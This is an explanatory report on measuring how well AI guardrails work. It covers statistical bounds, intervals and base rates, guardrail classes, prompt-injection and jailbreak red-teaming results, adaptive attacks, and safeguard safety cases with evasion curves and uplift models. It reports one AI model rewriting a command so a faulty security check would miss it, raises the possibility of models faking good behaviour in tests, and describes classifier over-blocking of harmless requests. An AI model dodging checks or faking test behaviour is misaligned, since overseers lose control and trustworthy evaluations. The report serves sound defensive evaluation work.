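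The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. For 300 attempts, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. The tester can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the sample sizes for other targets. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 clean attempts, below 1% takes 299 and below 0.1% takes 2,995, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts. *R-BED* also warns that "a bound is not a measurement". Even if the refund service never missed, 300 refusals would give the same 1% bound.

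A bound is most useful when the tester has chosen a tolerance beforehand. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of whether an evaluation procedure would wrongly accept any of 20 components in a comparison group. The procedure accepted none, but its rate of wrong acceptance could still be as high as 13.9%, or about one in seven. That upper limit passed because it was below the 20% tolerance the researchers had set in advance.

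The "95%" describes how often the procedure works, not the probability that this particular service is safe. A service with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would pass the 300-attempt test 4.9% of the time. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems, argues that regulators and legal frameworks must explicitly allow for errors of this kind. Repeating the test makes these errors more likely. If the shop ran it ten times on such a service, it would have a 40% chance of at least one clean run, and it could report only that run. A plan should therefore say how many times the tester may run the test, and a report should include the failed runs.

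The tester should also decide beforehand what happens after one failure. One overpayment in 300 attempts raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and the tester would need 473 attempts in total, with only one failure, to get it back below 1%. For the refund limit, the engineers should find out why the service overpaid and fix the cause rather than add attempts. The tester should then run a fresh sample, since a repair aimed at one known case may not cover similar ones.

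The 1% bound applies to the mixture of five kinds of attempt. For any one kind, such as split refunds, the tester has only 60 refusals, so the bound is 4.9%. A shop that wants a 1% bound for split refunds alone needs about 300 attempts of that kind.

Some methods give much looser bounds from the same data. *Bounding the Black Box* uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages that is known to be conservative. Applied to 300 refusals, it gives an upper bound of 7.1% instead of 1%. As the paper acknowledges, a bound this loose might lead developers to spend heavily on retraining a system that was already safe enough, or even to abandon it.

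Clean results become less informative as failures become rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures this with a likelihood ratio, which shows how far a result should shift the odds between two possibilities. Suppose the shop thinks the miss rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 300 refusals, the odds on the higher rate fall from even to about 0.22 to 1. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall only to about 0.86 to 1, so the shop has learned little.

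Kaur compared eight sets of AI safety tests against this standard. The sets were large enough to test for common kinds of harm but too small by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. Finding no failures in a few hundred cases can be good evidence against a 1% failure rate, but it is almost no evidence against a one-in-a-million rate.

### Intervals around other rates

Most controls that judge content fail some of their tests. The tester sends the shop's email filter 200 abusive emails, each written to win a refund the sender isn't owed, and the filter lets 20 through. The observed miss rate is 10%, but another 200 emails would probably give a slightly different figure, so the tester needs an interval.

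The textbook method takes the observed rate *r* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). Here that gives 5.8% to 14.2%. But for the refund service's clean run of 300 refusals, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method's results as poor and erratic when a rate is very high or very low, especially in small samples.

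The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 20 misses in 200, the Wilson interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. It is not centred on 10% because the formula pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small AI evaluations, after simulations in which the textbook method's intervals contained the true value less often than they should. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative, performed best on simulated yes-or-no results. A tester who needs guaranteed coverage can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact but usually wider than necessary.

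The miss rate alone doesn't show how much the filter helps, because the model might have refused many of the abusive emails without it. *R-BED* recommends running otherwise identical tests with the control on and off. Suppose the agent proposes an undeserved refund for 40 of the 200 emails with the filter off, and for 4 with it on. The filter appears to cut the rate to a tenth, from 20% to 2%. *R-BED* advises a more cautious comparison, which divides the upper bound on the rate with the control by the lower bound on the rate without it. The Wilson bounds are 5.0% and 15.0%, so the test supports only the claim that the filter cuts undeserved refund proposals to a third or less.

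### Why most alarms can be false

A filter that blocked every email would have a miss rate of zero, so a tester must also measure the false-block rate, the share of legitimate cases that a control stops. This rate has a different denominator from the miss rate, which is a share of abusive requests. To measure the false-block rate, the tester sends 2,000 ordinary customer emails, and the filter holds back 20, or 1%.

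In the test, 180 of the filter's 200 alarms were correct. The same filter might then screen a month's 50,000 refund requests, of which 50 are abusive.

| | Filter holds it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests | about 500 | about 49,450 | 49,950 |

The filter catches 45 abusive requests and holds about 500 legitimate ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. The filter is unchanged, but only one email in a thousand is abusive in use, compared with one in eleven in the test. The share of emails that are abusive is the base rate, and predicting what share of alarms will be real requires knowing it.

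A single accuracy figure hides the problem. The filter is right on about 99% of the 50,000 requests, but a filter that never held anything would be right on about 99.9%. Cuneo and colleagues give a related warning that an overall accuracy score can obscure a small but unacceptable set of errors.

Catching the last five abusive requests would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half. The shop also needs a better estimate of the false-block rate to plan staffing. The Wilson interval for 20 blocks in 2,000 emails runs from about 0.65% to 1.5%, or 320 to 770 false alarms a month.

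False alarms can also weaken a control, because somebody has to review them. COSO lists "alert fatigue causing missed incidents" among the risks of AI-powered monitoring. A clerk who has cleared eleven honest customers in a row may not look closely at the twelfth. COSO tells organisations to decide what rates of false alarms and missed incidents they can accept, then adjust the filter's threshold as results come in.

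The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. The refund service caps the loss at $100 per order, so if each abusive request concerns one order, the shop loses at most $500 a month to the five that get through, while 500 honest customers wait for their refunds. The shop might reasonably loosen the filter and accept a few more misses. If the agent could send $10,000, the same two error rates might call for a stricter filter.

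The shop can learn little about its misses from live traffic. It can count false alarms because a clerk reviews every email the filter holds, but the five abusive requests the filter passed are scattered among more than 49,000 other emails. A clerk who checked 1,000 of the passed emails at random would find none of the five about nine times out of ten. Cuneo and colleagues note that an absence of incidents is informative only where detection and record-keeping could have revealed them. The shop therefore has to plant abusive emails to measure its miss rate, and the accuracy of that measurement depends on how realistic the planted emails are.

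### When the test stops resembling use

Both the 3/*n* rule and the Wilson interval assume that test cases are independent and come from the same population as the cases the control will meet in use. Kaur turns this into three conditions for any safety evaluation: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in use, and good results must extend beyond the particular examples in the test. Adding test cases helps satisfy the first condition but not the other two.

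Trials may not be independent even when the tester thinks they are. A tester might think of ten tricks and ask a language model to reword each one 30 times, which makes 300 emails. If the filter treats all versions of a trick alike, the tester has run only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, not the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. Sending an identical $140 request to the refund service 300 times has the same problem, because conventional software normally gives the same answer every time.

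To test for ordinary mistakes, the shop can draw random emails from its own records so that the test resembles real use. It has to refresh the sample as products and customers change.

Attackers are harder to sample because they adapt. If a filter has a true miss rate of 1% on the tester's population of abusive emails, and its errors are independent, a fraudster who sends 100 different emails from that population has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The fraudster can then reuse the wording that worked and share it with others. The filter may miss close to 100% of emails with that wording, so its miss rate in use will rise if the wording spreads. The 1% was correct for the emails in the test, but the fraudster has changed which emails arrive.

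Kaur argues that changing the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumed threat or the way the tester draws the sample can change a measured harm rate even when the model stays the same. A report that gives a filter's miss rate without describing the attacks is therefore incomplete.

When a control has to stop an attacker, measuring how much effort a skilled person needs to get past it can be more informative than measuring what share of a fixed list of attacks succeeds. Rewording an email doesn't get past the refund limit, so a fraudster has to look for a different kind of request, such as a second order number for the same lamp. An assessor who reads the source code can search for these requests directly, while another 300 attempts of the same five kinds would miss them all.

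## Classes of guardrail and how each is tested

Unlike the refund limit, most of the shop's guardrails evaluate text, so a fraudster might get past them just by rewording an email. Guardrails can act at five points in the refund agent's work. Where a guardrail acts determines what input it receives, and so what a tester should give it.

| Guardrail | What it sees | Typical miss | Typical false block | Suitable test |
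|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Everything in the model's input | The agent writes a backdated receipt for an insurance claim | The agent won't discuss a broken kitchen knife | Harmful requests and similar harmless ones; share of each that the model refuses |
| Input filter | The customer's email | An abusive email in unfamiliar wording | An honest but furious complaint | Labelled emails; miss rate and false-block rate |
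| Screening of tool results | Order notes, courier updates and other retrieved text | An instruction to the agent planted in an order note | A courier's genuine note that reads "refund this customer" | Tasks with and without planted instructions; how often the agent follows one, and how often it finishes the real task |
| Output filter | The draft reply | A vaguely worded promise of a free replacement | An accurate summary of the refund policy | Labelled drafts; share of bad replies sent and of good replies held |
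| Check on tool calls | The tool's name and values, sometimes with the conversation | A $60 refund for an undamaged lamp | A second try at a refund that bounced | Forbidden and permitted calls; whether money moved |

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. The two need different guardrails. A retrieval tool, such as a shop's order lookup, can bring hostile text to the model, so the shop should screen the result. A refund tool moves money, so the shop must check the call before it runs.

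### Refusals trained into the model

Developers train models to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Some also train them to put the system's own instructions above text from users and third parties, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). A model trained this way refuses by writing a different reply. No separate program makes the decision, so the shop has no threshold to adjust and no log of refusals unless it builds one.

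Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one language model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports a test of refusals in seven languages. Without added instructions, the model gave harmful help on 5.3% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat product, the rate of harmful help fell to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose to 0.3%. A shop that writes its own instructions can't assume either pair of figures applies to its agent.

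The grading also affects the miss rate. Anthropic counted a reply as a failure if it declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, even if it also discouraged the activity. A more lenient grader would have reported fewer misses from the same replies.

Testing only single requests is incomplete, because a support case may run to several emails. In Anthropic's child-safety tests without added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. Another model played the user in those conversations. The two tests used different grading, so the gap only roughly measures how much harder the longer conversations were.

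An agent also has to refuse to take harmful actions. Anthropic gave the model coding tools and ran 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate or borderline ones, ten times each. The model refused in 90.3% of the malicious runs and helped in 98.4% of the others. The 610 malicious runs repeat only 61 different requests, so the refusal rate is less precise than it would be with 610 different requests.

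### Filters on emails and replies

When the input filter fires, the shop can hold the email for a clerk, ask the customer to write again or pass the email to a different model. When the output filter fires, the harness can discard the draft and ask the model for another. The tester should score the reply that finally goes out, because a second or third draft may get past a filter that stopped the first.

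An output filter can't undo a refund. By the time the agent drafts "I've refunded your $64", the refund service has already issued the refund, so holding the reply only keeps the customer from hearing about it.

Each filter also checks only part of the exchange. The draft reply "Yes, we can do that" is harmless if the customer asked for a paper invoice, but not if they asked for a free replacement every year. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, an "exchange classifier" that assesses the reply together with the request. A test set for such a filter has to contain whole exchanges, including pairs in which the same reply is acceptable after one request but not after another.

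### Tool results and tool calls

The shop's order records include notes that customers typed at checkout, and the courier's website returns text that the shop didn't write. A screening program checks this text before the model acts on it. If the program finds something that looks like an instruction to the agent, it can remove the text, warn the model or stop the task. The useful measure is how often the agent follows a planted instruction, because the model may ignore some that the screening program misses.

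Anthropic reports this measure with and without screening. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against a coding agent in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts in each, and then repeated the test with a stronger attacker.

| Attacker | Successful attempts, screening off | Successful attempts, screening on | Scenarios with any success, off | Scenarios with any success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
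| Original | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Screening cut the share of successful attempts by about 78% in both tests, but against the stronger attacker it eliminated successes in only two more scenarios. The first pair of columns might matter most to a shop that expects occasional, clumsy attempts, while the last pair matters more if a single success would be disastrous.

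These figures also depend on which model answered after a different filter flagged a request. Anthropic's filter for hacking-related content sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response in the original attacker's test. The attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The refund agent could have the same problem if its email filter passes suspicious messages to a cheaper model. That model would then handle the shop's most dangerous emails, so the tester has to attack it too.

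A check on tool calls may read only the tool's name and values, as the refund service does, or may use a classifier that also takes the conversation as input. When the check blocks a call, the model usually receives an error message and can try something else, so the tester should let the agent run to the end of the task and then look at the payment records.

Anthropic tested screening combined with a tool-call classifier (which also approves calls in some products) on a web-browsing agent, with ten attack attempts in each of 110 environments. Without these safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, and with both, none did. The ten attempts in each environment were probably similar, so it is safer to count 110 independent trials, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.7% on the attack success rate rather than 0.3%. Testers had also developed the attacks against an earlier model, so the result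 doesn't cover attacks adapted to the new combination.

### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

Every guardrail outside the model can use fixed rules, a learned classifier or both. Suppose the shop wants to keep payment card numbers out of its replies, and writes the rule "hold any reply that contains 16 digits in a row". This rule defines whether each possible reply should be held. A tester can try replies with 15, 16 and 17 digits in a row, read the code and be fairly sure that the rule works as written.

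The rule may still fail its objective. It passes a card number with spaces in it and blocks a 16-digit parcel tracking number. Both are design faults that will recur on every such reply until somebody changes the rule.

Fixed rules can be very strong when the shop can write down exactly what it forbids. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was guarding. The only defence that leaked nothing was a check on outgoing replies, carried out by ordinary application code and tested in 15,000 attacks. No comparable check could recognise every unfair promise to a customer, because nobody can list all the ways to word one.

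A rule that matches the form of an action is weaker than a rule about its effect. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a faulty security check was blocking all of the model's version-control commands. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not detect it, and another guardrail then blocked the command. The refund limit is harder to avoid this way because it applies to the amount itself.

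A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each email a score, and the filter holds the email if the score reaches a threshold. There is no specification of the correct score for a given email, so the tester can only estimate the rates of misses and false alarms from emails that people have already judged. To reduce misses, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". For Claude Fable 5, released earlier in 2026, the company made the margin for cybersecurity requests larger than for previous models.

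Both error rates change with the inputs, even when the threshold stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues set two filters to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The effect can be far larger on specialised material. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% because of its safeguards. Anthropic later moved the boundary of its biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests.

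The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on detection alone, and recommends fixed limits on tools and actions that no text in the model's input can override. It also accepts that fixed limits alone may restrict useful work too much. The refund agent needs both its $100 limit and its email filter, because the limit allows a $60 claim whether it is honest or false, and the filter can't guarantee a maximum loss.

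### One filter's measured performance

Cunningham and colleagues give unusually full figures for a filter in commercial use. Anthropic built it to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers tried to find a single method to make the protected model answer eight forbidden questions in detail. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

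| Filter | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the older filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter, separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

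The production version is cheap because it reuses work the protected model has already done. Its first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal signals as the model writes. The probe reads everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which costs more to run. For those exchanges, the final score is:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

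If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the exchange never reaches the classifier. Testing the classifier alone would therefore leave out some of the harmful exchanges that the system fails to catch.

The 3.5% compares one filter with another, so it doesn't show how much computing the filter adds to running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first published design added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

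The researchers measured refusals by running the production version in shadow mode on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording the filter's decisions without enforcing them. The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as false ones, so the false-block rate can hardly be higher than that. At the same rate, the shop would hold about 25 of its 50,000 monthly refund requests. But a filter trained on weapons questions would catch almost none of the fraudulent requests, and these figures don't predict how a fraud filter would perform.

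The miss rate is harder to estimate. The closest figure comes from about 7,000 exchanges produced in earlier attacks by testers whose exchanges had not been used to train the filter. An early version of the probe, working alone, let about 1.4% of these attacks succeed. The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not comparable, because it counts rare, broad successes among many failed experiments.

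The ranking of the four filters is also less certain than the table suggests. At the older filter's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so a filter no better than that one would have about a 12% chance of showing one or none, if the attempts are independent. The results also depend on the testers' skill. Nobody in the paid testing programme found a method that defeated the two-stage version on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found broadly effective methods, using automated tools and substantial effort.

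### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the test, often against another system. Real attackers adapt to the guardrail they face, but the attacks in the set stay the same. The developer may also have trained the guardrail on the same or similar examples.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes a January 2025 US government exercise that made the difference clear. The team tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where the agent encounters planted instructions while doing ordinary tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The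 strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Using separate tasks showed that the attack didn't depend on the details of the tasks used to develop it.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, almost all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 tries. The attacks evidently worked much less often on some tasks than on others, a difference that can't be seen in the average.

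*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later extended the finding from one model to 12 published defences. Attacks adapted to these defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. This standard is stricter than a shop needs against someone who wants $100, but it suits an agent that protects valuable assets.

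Public competitions brought large numbers of human attackers into testing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. A team that has to reuse existing attacks should therefore choose ones that succeeded against the most resistant models.

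By 2026, the strongest models resisted most old attacks, so testing them with a fixed set of attacks revealed little about their remaining weaknesses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful aims and found that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies accounted for most of the remaining successes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that several specialised defences did well against fixed attacks but let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

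Anthropic's September figures show how much a single model's results depend on the choice of test. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks. The automated attackers in the earlier table succeeded on 9.26% and 56.87% of single attempts with screening off. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is not exact. Gray Swan had also trained its attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Real attackers rarely have that advantage, and CAISI's testers gave it up by setting tasks aside. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026.

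Fixed sets are still good for narrower questions. The shop can run the same 200 abusive emails after every change to its filter, and a jump in misses would show that the change made the filter worse. Fixed sets can also confirm that a repair worked. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked one known method of attack in over 99% of cases. This is evidence that Anthropic had dealt with that method, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

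An adaptive test can also mislead if the attacker is too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train models against planted instructions, describes an automated adaptive attacker that never received a useful signal about which attempts came closer to success. The researchers did not count its failure as evidence of robustness, and limited their claims to fixed attacks. A tester can check for this problem by running the same attacker with the guardrail switched off. If the attacker can't win an undeserved refund from the unprotected agent, its failure against the protected one is no evidence that the guardrail works.

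## Measuring how well safeguards resist deliberate misuse

A safeguard evaluation measures how much effort a person needs to get harmful help from an AI system despite its safeguards, rather than a miss rate. This effort matters most when the harm comes from the help itself. The shop's refund service limits what a fraudster can take on one order, but a person who asks a general-purpose AI assistant how to defraud hundreds of shops, then carries out the plan without the assistant's further help, faces no such limit.

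### The five-step principles

In February 2025 the UK government's AI safety body proposed a process for such evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. A usage policy that forbids fraud might become the requirement that safeguards prevent a person with no experience of fraud from getting useful help with it.
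2. List the safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, stop users from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep some people out altogether. Maintenance safeguards, such as repairs to newly found weaknesses, keep the others effective.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
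4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers will find new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to, and share the reasoning with outsiders for review.

These steps don't establish how much protection is enough. If a red team needs 50 hours to get past the safeguards, somebody still has to judge whether 50 hours would deter the people who want to misuse the system. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a method for making that judgement. The AI Security Institute, where several of them work, presents the method as one option among others in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

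### From harmful requests to evasion curves

The method is illustrated with a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice is defined as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.

Experts on the harm first write a set of requests that a misuser would need the assistant to fulfil. The set should cover each stage of the work, in roughly the proportions a real misuser would need. The people who build the safeguards must not see the set, because they might tune the safeguards to those requests. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer can substitute safer ones but must justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards equally thoroughly against both kinds of request.

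A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. Its members should be more skilled than the expected misusers, so that their times are more likely to be too short than too long. The developer hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and checks that they own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to pass. It also runs a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Red-teamers may reword or split a request, start with the easiest requests and buy known methods on the black market. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. The red-teamers see their scores, so they get more feedback than a real misuser would.

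The safeguards in the test stand in for the deployed ones and may differ slightly. For example, the developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours to stop newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, could get through the whole set of test requests before the next update. A real misuser would have to stop and act on the answers, and the experts judge that no novice could use more than three a day. The test therefore triggers an update after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

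The result for each red-teamer is an evasion curve, which relates the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer combines and extends these curves into a single trend.

### Why account bans have a separate test

The developer also bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and checks users' identities so that a banned person can't easily open another account. If it banned red-teamers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results would be more erratic. So in the main test, the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time.

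A separate red team sets the time penalty for losing an account by measuring how long it takes to get a new one past the identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for methods that the red team can't legally try. Suppose a red-teamer spends 30 hours getting ten requests fulfilled and would have lost one account in that time. If a replacement account takes 10 hours, the curve shows 40 hours for ten requests.

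Many evaluations leave out bans. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, today's evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards and don't cover access controls or monitoring after launch. Realistic tests are also hard to run, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* attributes partly to the pace at which developers build and release models.

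### The uplift model

An uplift model converts evasion times into expected damage. Clymer and colleagues compare three situations: no assistant, an unprotected assistant and an assistant with safeguards. In each, the yearly risk is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of misuse attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The time-cost curve *p*(*t*) gives the probability of success after investing time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time misusers are willing to invest. Only the time-cost curve changes between the three situations. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the unprotected assistant's curve, apparently by mistake.)

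Experts estimate the curve without an assistant, *p*₀, and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the unprotected curve, *p*₁. The developer then stretches *p*₁ to get the curve with safeguards, *p*₂. If a misuser makes *Q* requests a week and needs time *E*(*r*) to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

In other words, safeguards delay a misuser's progress by the evasion time.

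In an invented example, a developer thinks that its assistant could help novices run refund-fraud schemes, each of which would take $100,000 from online shops if it succeeded. Experts expect 100 attempts a year. A misuser makes ten requests a week, and getting ten requests past the safeguards takes 40 hours, as in the ban example. That adds a working week to every week of progress, so a misuser gets only as far in eight weeks with the protected assistant as they would have in four with the unprotected one.

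| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Success without assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 30 | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| 16 weeks | 10 | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Expected successes a year | | 1.6 | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| Expected damage a year | | $160,000 | $1,340,000 | $320,000 |

The 0% at the top of the last column assumes that two weeks with the unprotected assistant would give no chance of success.

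The uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it. The assistant would add $1.18 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $160,000 with them. If the developer had set a threshold of $250,000, it could release the assistant only with safeguards.

Other models define uplift as a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the probability that an attack succeeds with AI by the probability that it succeeds without AI. In the fraud example, the average attempt succeeds 3.2% of the time with the protected assistant and 1.6% without it, a ratio of 2. That ratio could mean two extra frauds a year or two thousand, so a developer with a damage threshold needs to measure uplift as a difference instead.

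The answer also depends on what "without the assistant" includes. Safeguards vary greatly between companies, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), so a person blocked by one assistant might turn to another. If the starting risk includes a competitor's poorly protected assistant, the uplift from this developer's assistant looks smaller, even though shops lose just as much money.

### The argument as a tree of claims

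A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its authors break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to test or for an expert to judge. Slightly simplified, the case that Clymer and colleagues present looks like this:

- The assistant does not raise the risk above the threshold.
  - It could do so only through one known route to harm.
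  - With safeguards in place, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
    - The developer corrects problems within a month of detecting them.
    - The evaluations do not understate the risk forecast for a month ahead.
      - The test requests represent what misusers would ask.
      - The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use.
      - The red team is more able than novice misusers, and as well equipped.
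      - The assistant behaves the same way in the test and in use.
      - The time cost of bans is not overstated.
      - The uplift model errs on the side of caution, even if the safeguards suddenly fail.
    - The risk forecast for a month ahead is below the threshold.
  - The safeguards stay in place.

The top claim depends on every branch, but some branches are much harder to support than others.

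The claim that the test requests are representative becomes harder to defend as the number of routes to harm grows. If misusers can cause harm with easier requests than those tested, the red team's hours overstate the protection. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy or close to harmless, because a misuser who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

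The claim about the red team's ability can become outdated. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on an automated red-teaming system that attacked three generations of the company's biological weapons filters, using eight test questions. It matched or beat the best human bounty entry in all 24 comparisons and took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounty programmes. Novices don't have that system, but they have other AI models. If those models can search for attacks for them, an evasion curve based only on human effort will overstate the effort novices need.

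The evidence that the assistant behaves the same way in testing and in use is mostly expert reasoning. Clymer and colleagues considered it unlikely that a model would have goals that would lead it to help novices cause this harm. They also judged that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement applied to the models of 2025, and newer models need tests that assume the model may act against its safeguards.

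The claim that the developer will repair safeguards in time depends on the developer noticing problems, so its red team keeps working after launch and searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, and the right period depends on how quickly a misuser could do harm.

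### Expert guesses in the model

Red teaming provides only the evasion times. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage they would do and how often they would succeed without AI. In the fraud example, 157 attempts a year instead of 100 would push the added damage above $250,000, even if the red team's results stayed the same. The model also assumes that the assistant doesn't affect the number of attempts. If the assistant drew in 30 people a year who would not otherwise have tried, the added damage would be $256,000.

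Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and some false assumptions. They argue that a developer can choose cautious values, and that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also recognise that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily, a problem they leave to future work.

Their reply is strongest when the developer publishes its inputs. Critics can then argue about whether 157 attempts, the point at which the verdict changes, is plausible. They would have much less to examine if the developer said only that the safeguards were "robust".

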